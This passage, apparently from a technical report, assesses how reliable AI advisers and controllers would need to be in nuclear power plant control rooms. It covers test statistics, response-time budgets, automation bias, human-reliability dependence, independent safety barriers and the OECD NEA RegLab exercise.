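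The best-known success also comes from aviation, where Stanford researchers in 2017 checked networks designed for ACAS Xu, a version of the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. The researchers proved several properties, for example that a network would never give a certain kind of advice when the other aircraft was far away, and found inputs that violated others. Later tools can check larger networks, but language models with billions of parameters are far too large for them. No commercial nuclear plant is known to have relied on such a proof for a control-room adviser.

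For a small feedwater network, engineers might prove that the proposed power cut never exceeds 40 points anywhere in the operating envelope. A proof about the water level would depend on how accurately its equations described the steam generator. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about all software proofs in 1993. They also noted that a proof can contain a mistake, in which case it provides no information about the true failure rate. In 2011 they complained that, although the tools had improved, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

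A proof is therefore the better way to show that the command stays within its limits, because 299 tests could miss one bad input among millions. Tests are still needed to show whether the command is a good one for the real plant.

### Language models as operating advisers

Published tests of language models as advisers are far smaller than any of these campaigns. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to the simulator of a laboratory rig that imitates a small reactor's cooling loops. The researchers gave the model the rig's operating limits, such as 80°C for the coolant loops, and sensor readings converted into sentences, then had it advise on taking the system from idle to producing power. When a situation was ambiguous, the model asked for more information instead of guessing, as a crew would want. The researchers conclude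 that such a model can improve operators' decisions. By the test-count formula, however, success in one scenario supports only the claim that the model fails on fewer than 95% of demands.

*OperAItor* is more informative, though its plant is a simulated chemical reactor and distillation column. Without an adviser, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With software checks on their proposals, three of the four language models tested each reduced the stops to between five and eight. The checks helped the fourth and weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the most, reducing its stops from 13 to seven. Having a language model review the proposals sometimes made the outcome worse, so a second model needs testing before it is treated as a safeguard.

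Avoiding ten or more stops out of 18 is a real benefit, but it is still far from one failure in 100. In four of the scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, no single action the researchers examined could have prevented a stop. If all four ended in stops, the better advisers failed in one to four of the other 16. Even one failure in 16 is compatible with a true failure rate of 26%, and a perfect score on all 20 would have supported only p = 0.14. The researchers also chose the scenarios, so the mix may not match that of real faults.

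*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) sets language models the examination for US reactor operators. This is a reasonable test of knowledge, but a good mark gives little information about p. Human candidates must also demonstrate their skills on a simulator, and the examination questions don't test whether a candidate can respond in time while a situation is getting worse.

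Language models raise another difficulty because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. It produces text one word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each at random from several likely candidates. Users can often turn this randomness off, but small differences in the order of the computer's arithmetic may still change the answer. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a language model than for an ordinary trained network, which will normally pass the same test again.

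If an adviser proposes a harmful action in 10% of runs of a particular pump fault, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time. Engineers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (by the same formula, with p = 0.1). Repeats matter most when the set of scenarios is small and fixed. If an adviser had a 30% chance of failing in each of 20 scenarios, its total number of failures would commonly vary between four and eight from one set of runs to the next, so a difference between five stops and eight could be due to chance. *OperAItor* leaves repeated runs to future work, so its ranking of the models and checks is provisional.

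Repeating tests cannot replace testing new scenarios. Running each of ten pump faults thirty times gives 300 tests but covers only ten faults, and the tool may fail consistently on an eleventh. To bound p over all demands, engineers should draw at least 299 different faults in realistic proportions and run each once. If the tool passes, they can rerun the faults where a bad answer would do the most harm, to check whether it passed them by luck.

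## Fitting the answer and the crew's response into the time available

A real-time tool is reliable only if its answer is correct and arrives early enough for the crew to check it and for the plant to respond. In the hypothetical feedwater case, even a perfect proposal would be useless if it appeared eleven minutes after the alarm.

### Where the ten minutes go

Engineers at the invented plant divide up the 600 seconds after the alarm like this:

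| Step | Time allowed | Time since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Collect enough readings to show the trend | 60 s | 60 s |
| Check the readings and transfer them | 10 s | 70 s |
| Compute the proposal | 20 s | 90 s |
| Crew confirms or rejects it | 240 s | 330 s |
| Plant reduces power | 240 s | 570 s |
| Spare | 30 s | 600 s |

Computing takes 20 seconds, while the crew and the plant take 480, so a faster computer would hardly help. Cutting power by 20 points at 5 points a minute takes 240 seconds, so the reduction has to start within 360 seconds of the alarm, whether or not the crew follows the AI.

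Suppose that 1% of computations overrun by more than the spare 30 seconds, and 1% of answers are wrong. If these failures are independent, the share of demands that fail is:

**1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199**

About 2% of answers are late or wrong, twice what the plant allows. The developers could get back to 1% by halving both rates. Whether lateness and error are independent matters little, because the total can only range from 1%, if the late answers are also the wrong ones, to 2%, if no answer is both.

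The crew is a bigger source of delay than the computer. If the crew's check takes 240 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60, it will use up the spare time on 31% of demands (assuming a normal distribution). Cutting that to 1% would require an average of about 130 seconds. The 240 seconds in the budget must therefore be a time that nearly every crew can meet, and the plant has to measure it in a simulator.

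### The slowest computation matters most

A trained network of fixed size does nearly the same number of calculations for every input, so its computing time is steady. An optimiser that keeps searching until it can't improve its answer takes longer on hard problems, which unusual faults often create. A language model takes longer to write a longer answer. At 25 words a second, 500 words take 20 seconds, but 1,500 words take a minute, 10 seconds more than the budget and the spare time combined.

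Delays can also come from the equipment around the model. A shared server or network is busiest when many alarms go off at once, which is when the crew needs the answer. The Browns Ferry plant blamed excessive network traffic for the loss of both pump controllers. Engineers should measure the total delay from sensor to screen on the plant's own equipment, under the heaviest load they can foresee.

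For simple control software, engineers can sometimes calculate an upper limit on the running time by adding up the times of the steps on the slowest path through the program. This is much harder on an ordinary computer that runs several programs at once, so they usually have to rely on measurements. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of computations are late, they need 598 timed runs without an overrun, according to the formula for failure-free tests.

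A cut-off limits the harm a late answer can do. Without it, the crew may keep waiting because an answer seems about to arrive. If no answer has appeared 120 seconds after the alarm, the screen shows that none is coming, and the crew still has 240 seconds to begin the fallback. When its time runs out, an optimiser can also return the best plan it has found, if that plan has passed all the checks.

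The cut-off turns late answers into missing ones, which are easier to notice. Under the earlier assumptions, the crew mishandles 10% of wrong answers but only 2% of missing ones. If 1% of demands get a wrong answer and another 1% get none, about 0.12% of demands would end in an uncorrected failure. That is still above the plant's ceiling of 0.1%, but much closer to it than 0.2%.

### Readings that go out of date

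If the crew follows the budget and starts the power cut 330 seconds after the alarm, the newest reading behind the proposal is 270 seconds old, and the forecast has to allow for this. Suppose each minute of delay lowers the steam generator's minimum level by 1 point, and the developers assumed the cut would start as soon as the proposal appeared, at 90 seconds. The cut then starts four minutes later than they assumed, so a forecast of 27% should be 23%. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of a trip rises from 1% to 16%.

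The tool should therefore forecast the result of a cut that starts when the crew can realistically start it, and show the latest time at which the plan is still valid. It can keep comparing new readings with its forecast while the crew checks the plan. But if it changes the plan every few seconds, the crew has to keep restarting its check. It would be better to leave the plan on the screen and withdraw it only if new readings show that it no longer meets the limits.

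Old data can also look new. A gauge that has lost its connection may keep displaying its last value, and a flow reading that arrives 20 seconds late may seem to contradict a current level reading. To catch this, the plant can timestamp each reading at the sensor, keep the clocks synchronised, and reject a set of readings whose times differ too much.

### Waiting for better evidence or acting early

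A longer series of readings gives a better estimate of how fast the pump is failing, but the level keeps dropping in the meantime. These invented figures show the trade-off:

| Time spent collecting readings | Standard deviation of the forecast error | Forecast lowest level | Chance of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 4.0 points | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| 60 s | 3.0 points | 27% | 1.0% |
| 120 s | 2.5 points | 26% | 0.8% |
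| 180 s | 2.3 points | 25% | 1.5% |

Waiting 120 seconds gives the lowest chance of a trip, but the extra minute uses up the spare 30 seconds and takes another 30 from the crew's check. An improvement of 0.2 percentage points is probably not worth that lost time. After 180 seconds, the better forecast no longer makes up for the water lost during the wait.

The crew may be able to start acting before they settle on a diagnosis. If every plausible diagnosis calls for a power cut of at least 10 points, they can begin a gradual cut of that size and decide what else to do while power falls. This wouldn't work if one of the likely diagnoses called for the opposite action, as can happen when a low water reading could mean either a real shortage or a faulty gauge.

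### When a safety analysis may count on the crew

Safety analysts "credit" an operator action when they assume that the crew will carry it out in time. They are deliberately slow to do so. In the UK the convention is 30 minutes, and the current guidance for inspectors is ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Automatic systems should deal with fast faults and keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without help. The clock starts when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. After that:

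**earliest credited action = 30 minutes, or the time needed to diagnose the fault and plan a response, whichever is later**

The plant must also show that the crew will finish before the last moment at which the safety system can still start in time.

Fast AI advice allows earlier credited action only if diagnosis would otherwise take more than 30 minutes. If AI shortens diagnosis from 20 minutes to 5, the earliest credited action is still at 30 minutes, and the plant gains only a larger margin. If it shortens diagnosis from 40 minutes to 25, the earliest credited action moves from 40 minutes to 30. But the safety analysis then depends on the AI, which would probably put it in a higher safety category and require much stronger evidence.

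ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes are not based on a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. An AI that produces a diagnosis in 90 seconds doesn't remove the stress or the alarms, and the crew also has to assess the diagnosis.

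The convention allows the feedwater tool. Operators may act within the 30 minutes for commercial reasons, such as avoiding a trip, as long as they cannot override a safety system that is working correctly. The plant can't count on such early action in its design-basis analysis, which covers the accidents that the designers foresaw. Probabilistic risk calculations use realistic times, so the plant can include the crew's chance of correcting the AI within ten minutes in its accident-frequency calculation if it has evidence for that chance.

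Regulators count the time available to the crew from different moments. WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, counts 30 minutes from the event that starts the fault. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, also counts from the fault but allows exceptions if they are justified. If a pump weakens for five minutes before any alarm sounds, 30 minutes counted from the alarm would end 35 minutes after the fault began, rather than 30. Comments from January 2008 in the NRC's files, on a draft list of operator times, raise the question of whether the list's 30 minutes start at the event or at the first indication of it.

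The NRC considered a time limit of its own for more than 20 years. NRC's *Item B-17* traces the question to 1978, when existing reactors relied on operators to respond to some faults by hand. By 2000 the agency's staff had proposed closing the question without a fixed limit, because training, staffing and emergency procedures had improved since Three Mile Island. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the agency independently, agreed in *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000).

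US plants can also use an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). It covers how to calculate, validate and document the time limits for manual actions. The current version is the 2019 edition, which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the times in an earlier edition were minimums that a plant's design had to provide before an analysis could count on the crew to act. They were not meant as times for procedures or training.

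The standard's older figures had a weak basis. According to an early report in the NRC's files, the people drafting the criteria recognised that they lacked adequate data. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised against using the 1994 edition to settle the question because nobody had made its technical basis available for review.

A case at the Salem 2 plant in New Jersey shows what the NRC expects when a plant relies on a fast human response. After a small pipe break, the crew would have to switch the emergency pumps from a storage tank to water collected inside the containment. The plant changed its procedure in 1996 and assumed the crew would have 11.3 minutes. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) explains why the agency found the evidence inadequate. In the hardest case, a valve would fail to close by itself. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that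 failure, so the timed trials left out the extra steps the crew would need. The analysis also ignored mistakes that operators could plausibly make.

The same could easily happen with an AI adviser. If operators practise only with correct advice, the timed trials leave out the most important case, which is incorrect advice. The NRC also quotes a rule from ANSI/ANS-58.8 that a single error in one manipulation by an operator must not take the plant beyond its design requirements. If an operator could carry out a whole power reduction by pressing "accept" on a screen, accepting a bad proposal would be a single error of this kind. The plant would therefore have to show that even the worst proposal the screen could offer would not take it beyond those requirements.

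### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for other evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they may follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In the feedwater case, an operator might ignore a falling level because the tool has not flagged it, or accept a power reduction that is plainly too small for the remaining flow.

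Good performance can make the problem worse, because people who have seen a tool give the right answer many times learn that checking is usually wasted effort and check less. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot missile system wrongly classified two friendly aircraft as threats. Its crews, who had far less time to respond than a reactor crew has, fired, and three people died. A later analysis blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that had not stressed independent checks.

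Most of the controlled experiments that Stein reports come from medicine and aviation:

| People and task | Result with correct or ordinary advice | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in 13 US states, diagnosing written cases | Accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points |
| Doctors in training, reading heart traces | – | Accuracy fell from 57% to 48% |
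| Chest-pain triage with GPT-4 | Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another | – |
| Pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator | – | Pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine on a false alert did so |

The clinicians lost 2.5 to 4 times as much accuracy from biased advice as they gained from accurate advice, even without the time pressure of ordinary clinical work. The pilots' result is the most worrying for a control room because they knew the right answer beforehand. A plant will learn little by asking its operators whether they would follow bad advice.

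Another of Stein's figures could underestimate q, the chance that the crew does not correct an AI failure. In several medical studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the computer's advice in 6 to 11% of cases. Those percentages are of all cases, including any in which the advice was right. If the advice was wrong in 20% of cases and misled clinicians in 8% of all cases, it misled them in 40% of the cases where it was wrong. In that example, a plant that used 8% for q would underestimate it by a factor of five.

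None of these results includes a response time, and they concern doctors and pilots rather than reactor operators. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant because it examines nuclear operators' situation awareness, which is how well they perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. The data came from 212 event reports from commercial Chinese plants and from simulator trials at different levels of automation. Training quality and stress had the most influence on situation awareness. But the model predicts operators' scores on a questionnaire, with an average error of 13.8%, and a good score doesn't establish that an operator would reject a wrong AI proposal in four minutes.

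A plant would need to run its own simulator experiment, in which crews face feedwater faults with advice that is mostly correct but occasionally wrong. It would record how many crews reject the wrong advice and start the fallback within 360 seconds. It would also need to run the same faults without the tool to learn whether the advice makes crews perform better or worse.

The sample will be small. If three crews out of 30 miss the error, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Even if 29 crews were tested and all of them caught the error, that would show only that q is at most 0.1, with 95% confidence. Testing the same crews repeatedly requires fewer crews, but a crew that has just learned it accepted a wrong proposal will be unusually suspicious of the next one. Each crew's response to the first wrong proposal it sees is therefore the best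 evidence of what would happen at the plant.

### How dependence tightens the AI's target

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors, has a simple way to allow for one error making another more likely. The usual formula comes from THERP, a method published in 1983. Applied to a crew that checks an AI, it is:

**q′ = d + (1 − d) × q**

Here q is the chance that the crew would miss an AI error if its judgement were independent of the AI. The share of cases in which the crew simply repeats the AI's error is d, and q′ is the resulting chance of missing it. THERP has five levels of dependence, and with q = 0.1 they give:

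| Dependence | d | Chance of missing an AI error, q′ | Highest permitted AI failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0069 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.0044 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.0018 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

At high dependence the formula becomes (1 + q) ÷ 2, so a 0.1 chance of missing an error becomes (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55. If the ceiling on accidents stays the same, the AI's permitted failure probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.0018. Demonstrating that takes about 1,650 tests without a failure, up from 299.

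High dependence also limits the benefit of ordinary training. If training makes operators ten times less likely to miss errors on their own, q falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but q′ falls only from 0.55 to 0.505. Reducing dependence from high to moderate would lower q′ to 0.23, even if q stayed at 0.1.

A second person helps less than one might expect. If an operator and a supervisor each independently missed one error in ten, they would both miss one in 100. But if the operator is highly dependent on the AI, and the supervisor on the operator, they would both miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). Stein cites experiments that support this, in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had not flagged.

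The accuracy of THERP's formula depends on the level of dependence chosen. The formula was designed for one human error following another, so applying it to a person checking a machine extends it beyond its original use. Chen and colleagues point out that the method rests on expert judgement and limited data. High dependence seems a sensible starting assumption for the feedwater crew, which sees the AI's answer before checking it, uses the same gauges and has only four minutes. A plant that wants to assume lower dependence should have to support that with simulator results. In its 2026 draft, ONR similarly asks plants to assess dependence between people and systems and to avoid unrealistically low error probabilities.

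### Whether explanations or displayed uncertainty help

The evidence that explanations protect people from bad AI advice is poor. In the study of clinicians in 13 states, biased advice lowered accuracy from its starting level by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those clinicians had time to read the explanations, whereas the feedwater crew has only four minutes, and reading a 400-word explanation at 200 words a minute would take up half of that.

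The kind of explanation may matter. Bye thinks it is more realistic for AI to explain the reasons for its conclusion than to explain how the automation works. The feedwater tool could give its reasons in one line, stating that feedwater flow is 85% of normal and falling, so power has to go below 85%. An operator can check the flow against a gauge in seconds. The 85% limit alone is also enough for the operator to catch some bad proposals, such as a plan that leaves power at 90%, which cannot match steam to 85% feedwater. It would not help the operator catch a cut that is too large.

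Showing uncertainty is worth trying, but there is less evidence that it works under pressure. Stein recommends showing a model's uncertainty and limits, but to people who review safety documents over months. The feedwater crew only needs to see whether the proposal meets the minimum forecast the plant set in advance. This helps only if the stated uncertainty is right, because a narrow interval around a wrong forecast could make the crew more confident in it.

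The crew can also check the AI's answer without taking extra time. During the 90 seconds the tool spends collecting data and computing, an operator can estimate the necessary power cut from the flow gauges and write it down. If the AI's figure is very different, the crew uses the fallback. This should reduce dependence on the AI because the operator commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. It may not always work, because the pilots in the simulator followed automated advice that contradicted their own earlier judgement. A fixed rule, such as rejecting any proposal more than 10 points from the crew's estimate, would make the decision depend less on how confident the operator feels at that moment.

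### Keeping the skill to act without the AI

The crew can make its own estimate only if it still knows how. If the plant has one feedwater fault a year and five crews share the work, each crew faces such a fault about once in five years. If the tool handles most of these faults, an operator could spend a whole career without calculating a power reduction by hand during a real one.

Bye asks whether people who have spent years only monitoring will still be able to intervene, and whether a new generation that has only ever monitored will learn how. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not make the required manual recovery. Stein cautions against attributing the accident to automation bias alone, but it shows how fragile a skill can be when automation normally does the job.

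Loss of skill directly affects the reliability target. The invented plant described earlier could accept a tool that gave a wrong output on 0.8% of demands and no output on another 1%, because the crew mishandled only 2% of the missing outputs. If lack of practice raises that 2% to 10% and the software stays the same, uncorrected failures rise from 0.1% to 0.18% of demands, and the plant exceeds its accident ceiling by 80%.

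Regular simulator sessions without the tool are the simplest answer. Sessions with deliberately wrong advice also help, because exposing people to real automation failures in training reduces the bias more than warning them that failures can happen, though it does not eliminate it. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. This would be useful training in a simulator, but on a running plant with ten minutes to act, the crew would waste time on deliberate errors.

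## Limiting what a wrong output can do

Practice makes a crew more likely to reject a bad proposal, but it will still accept some. The plant therefore needs other barriers to limit the damage. The company running the plant also has to decide how much of its safety case will rest on those barriers and how much on the AI.

### Whether to claim safety for the AI or for the systems around it

A safety claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that something will work when it is needed. Engineers could claim either that the AI's power reductions are safe or that simpler equipment will keep the reactor cool whatever the AI proposes.

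Bye discusses a tank in a chemical plant whose level an ordinary controller could not manage. A machine-learning controller managed it perfectly after engineers trained it. He applies the NRC's three questions about risk to judge whether a nuclear plant could use such a controller: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Tests can address the first two questions if the controller has few inputs and outputs, and a back-up safety system limits the consequences, so the plant needs to claim only limited reliability for the AI itself.

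Bye doesn't extend this argument to the shutdown system. Designers of that system rely on diverse equipment, analogue back-ups and mathematical proof, and the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital technology in it. He is also more lenient about AI outside the control loop, because a maintenance engineer has more time than an operator to question an answer. Inside the loop, he says nuclear plants need failure rates of around one in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million tests without a failure, which is a strong reason to base the safety claim on something other than the AI's tested reliability.

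Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, add that the restrictions that make a model predictable can also remove the abilities that make it useful. For a plant with an independent safety system, they would install the AI alongside the existing controller, and a monitor would decide in every control cycle which of the two is in control. The monitor would check the plant's state rather than the AI's commands, so those commands would be unrestricted until the plant approached a set limit. They would even let the AI keep learning in service. They accept that this makes the AI's own safety even harder to assure, but the safety claim in their design doesn't depend on the AI.

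Winther and Fredriksen describe needless activations of the safety system as mainly a reliability problem, which understates the risk. In the hypothetical plant, one extra trip a year would add one accident every 10,000 years, which is 1,000 times the ceiling. They also leave out how people interact with AI. The monitor can take control of a valve from the software, but it can't undo an operator's decision to stop a pump because of a wrong diagnosis. Their argument is therefore much stronger for AI that controls equipment than for AI that advises a crew.

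Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also want engineers to treat AI as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. They concede that the check may need AI too, for example when the task is recognising what a camera shows. The plant's operator would then still have to make a safety claim for an AI, the one doing the checking.

For the feedwater tool, the plant can mostly avoid this because simple equipment can measure flows and levels. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) supports claiming as little as possible for the AI. It reports that research has not yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but that AI can work alongside other technology in a wide range of nuclear uses. ONR does not present this as a formal regulatory position.

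### One-way data links

A one-way link, or data diode, lets an AI computer receive plant readings but stops it from sending commands, resets or stray traffic to the control network. The link typically has a light source at the plant's end of an optical fibre and a detector at the AI computer's end, with nothing to carry a signal back. Such a link would probably have prevented the Hatch shutdown, in which an update to a business computer reset data on a control system.

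The one-way link from the plant to the AI computer doesn't stop an operator from acting on wrong advice shown on a screen, and it doesn't filter out false readings. The AI computer can't request lost data again, so the plant should number its messages so that the AI can withhold its answer when some are missing. Software that moves a valve itself can't have this protection because it needs a path back to the plant.

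### Separating control from protection

US General Design Criterion 24 limits what control and protection systems may share. If a control component fails, or if a component that both systems use fails or is out of service, the rest of the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. IEEE 603, an engineering standard that US regulations incorporate, covers single events that could both make protection necessary and disable the channels that should provide it. It requires the plant to have other channels or equipment that such an event can't affect.

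Suppose a plant has three water-level gauges, and its protection system trips the reactor when any two read below 20%. An AI that controls feedwater uses gauge A. If A sticks at a high reading, the AI closes the feedwater valve and the real level falls. A will never read below 20%, so if B or C also fails, the reactor will not trip on low level. The plant could prevent this by adding a fourth gauge, by adding a separate trip for when feedwater flow falls below steam flow, or by making the AI use the middle of the three readings.

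Separation also covers wiring and data, so that an electrical fault or a locked-up AI computer can't stop the protection system. Separation works well against wrong commands if the protection system can measure their effects, but it doesn't help when one cause makes all three gauges read too high, or when a misled crew switches off the emergency cooling.

### Limits on what the AI may propose

The simplest limit is a fixed range. If the feedwater tool is allowed to propose only power cuts of 10 to 40 points, a small separate program can block a proposal to cut 90. But the program will still pass a proposal to cut 12 when the plant needs a cut of 25. It will also pass "no action needed", which may be the most harmful answer during a real fault. Command filters can adjust the range to the state of the plant, but they then depend on the sensors that measure that state.

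Limiting the kinds of action a tool can recommend is probably more valuable. For example, a plant can rule out bad advice to stop the auxiliary feedwater by giving the tool no way to recommend it. A wrong diagnosis could still lead the crew to consider stopping it, so the plant should apply the limit to everything the tool displays, including explanations.

### Checking the answer against physics and fixed rules

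A steam generator loses water whenever steam leaves faster than feedwater arrives:

**change in water mass per second = feedwater flow − steam flow**

A simple program can reject some wrong forecasts by comparing the water entering a steam generator with the steam leaving it. Suppose the tool forecasts that the water level will recover after its proposed cut in feedwater, with 380 kilograms of feedwater arriving each second and 400 kilograms of steam leaving. The program would reject this forecast because the steam generator would lose 1.2 tonnes of water a minute. The check needs no training data, and an engineer can read the rule. It fails if the feedwater gauge reads 6% too high, because the gauge would then show 403 kilograms a second, more than the steam leaving. The program should also track the mass of water over a minute or so, since steam bubbles can briefly move the level in the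 opposite direction.

A check is most useful when it measures something the AI doesn't. In one application that ONR studied, AI would pick out items of nuclear waste from camera images, with a detection performance of about 80%. A gamma detector that doesn't use AI would then verify their radioactivity. The detector can correct some of the AI's visual mistakes because it doesn't use the image. But it checks only the items the AI has picked out, so something else has to find the ones the AI overlooks.

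Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID (Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis) uses physics to diagnose faults. Argonne's *Diagnosis of fast-acting faults* explains that the code samples plant sensors and compares their trends with steady conditions. If something is abnormal, it infers possible causes from how each fault affects the readings and how the components connect.

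The most informative results come from the feedwater system of a working pressurised water reactor. In *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues applied Argonne's physics-based method to the plant's records. They calculated some unmeasured flows from the conservation of mass and energy, then fitted their models to data from a start-up, between 40% and 100% power. Just after the start-up, the method showed that two heaters, which warm the feedwater on its way to the steam generators, were transferring less heat than expected. The plant's operator later confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally.

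The method could not establish whether the cause was a loss of performance in both heaters, for example through deposits on their tubes, or an error in the gauge for total feedwater flow. Nguyen and colleagues thought a gauge fault less likely because the error would have had to develop over 17 days and then stop growing.

They also added 3°C to the readings of two temperature sensors, one at a time. The method identified the faulty sensor at one heater's inlet because the other heater gets its water from the same pipe and should show the same inlet temperature. It had no such comparison for the outlet sensor and could only narrow the fault to three sensors. The researchers listed 19 possible faults in the two heaters and their sensors. The method should detect all of them, but according to their table, only seven produce a pattern that no other fault shares.

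These results are encouraging because the data came from a real plant, but one real anomaly and two artificial faults are too few to establish an error rate. The method would also have been little help with a failing feedwater pump, because the plant lacked the flow and pressure gauges that Nguyen and colleagues needed to build a diagnostic model of its feed pumps. Their equations also assume nearly steady conditions, with no water or heat building up or draining away. This assumption suits slow wear but not a falling steam generator level, which means that water is draining away.

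KOTA Radio's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* reports another successful test of PRO-AID in Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. The loop circulates liquid sodium, so the test is only indirect evidence for a water-cooled plant.

### A timed fallback

A timer detects late and missing answers. It needs its own clock and power supply, because a timer on the AI's computer may lock up when the computer does. Many programs send a regular signal to show that they are running, but a program can keep sending this signal while its forecast is frozen. The signal should therefore include the time of the newest reading used in the forecast.

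A timer cannot detect a wrong answer that arrives on time. The fallback may also be wrong for the fault. For example, a power cut of 25 points prepared for one weak pump will be too small when two pumps are failing.

When AI controls equipment directly, the fallback can be Winther and Fredriksen's handover to the old controller. It has to happen early enough for that controller to recover the plant. For a falling water level, the monitor must act when its gauge shows no less than:

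**trip level + rate of fall × recovery time + gauge error**

Suppose the level is falling by 2 points a minute, the old controller needs two minutes to stop the fall, and the gauge may read 2 points too high. With a trip level of 20%, the handover has to happen at a gauge reading of 26% or above. If a second pump fails and the rate doubles, 26% is too late, because the real level could already be 24% and would drop to 16% in the next two minutes, tripping the reactor. The plant must also show that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old controller.

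### How separate barriers fail together

Risk analysts often allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, which is the share of a barrier's failures that also disable the other barrier:

**P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

Here p is the chance that each barrier fails on a demand. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both barriers fail on about 11 demands in 10,000, compared with one if their failures were independent. Shared causes account for ten of those 11, so a third barrier exposed to the same causes would barely reduce the total.

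In the invented plant, barriers could lose their independence in these ways:

| What the barriers share | How they could fail together | What would reduce the link |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Heat makes all the level gauges read too high, which misleads the AI, its cross-check and the protection system | A trip that uses another quantity, such as feedwater flow |
| Training data | The AI and a second model both learned from records in which crews always restored the level | Records that include the crew's actions, or a check that needs no training |
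| Simulator | Two networks learned only from pumps that never wear out | Tests with data from worn pumps |
| Assumptions | The permitted range and the fallback both allow for only one weak pump | A separate team that lists possible faults without seeing the first list |

Two neural networks trained on the same simulator can make the same errors, so different designs and internal weights don't guarantee that they are independent. Training adjusts each network's weights to match the simulator's answers. If the simulator is wrong about how a worn pump behaves, both networks learn the same error, and better training makes them copy it more closely. Where the simulator has no examples, both networks have to extrapolate from similar cases, and they may do so in the same wrong way.

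Let h be the chance that a network trained on this simulator fails on a particular fault. Some faults are harder than others, so h varies. If two networks differ only by chance, then:

**P(both fail) = average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h**

The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard. Suppose 1% of real faults involve a worn pump, and each network fails on 90% of those but on only 0.1% of the others. Each network then fails on about 1% of all faults. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01% of faults, but here both fail on 0.81%. The second network would catch only about one in five of the faults that the first one misses.

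Tests in the same simulator would understate how often the networks fail together. The test cases would include no worn pumps, and without them the networks would fail together about once in a million faults. There seems to be no published measurement of how often networks trained on one nuclear simulator fail together, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Training one network on a second simulator would help, unless the two simulators used the same formulas for boiling or the same data on pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be different from the systems they check and demonstrably more reliable, and a twin network trained on the same simulator would meet neither condition.

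### The first international RegLab

Regulators, plant operators and developers worked through many of these problems in RegLab #1, the first cycle of a project under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). They held a structured discussion of a hypothetical application rather than a plant trial, so the exercise provides no error rates. Sefta and Smeatham (2025) also explain in *International Regulatory Sandbox* that such an exercise is not a regulator's endorsement of a technology.

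OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute and the nuclear regulators of Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US as supporters. EPRI and an IAEA network for innovation at operating plants also cooperated. About 30 people attended the main workshop in Toronto on 23 and 24 October 2025, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

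One use considered for AI was to monitor live data from many sensors for behaviour outside the plant's normal pattern. The aims were to detect faults early, manage the plant's changing risk, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running closer to the limits and conditions of operation.

The participants also developed a mock safety case, a rehearsal of the argument a plant would make to its regulator. It covered safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (the checks against diverting nuclear material to weapons). Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported in April that they examined this case and the proposed application in depth over two workshops.

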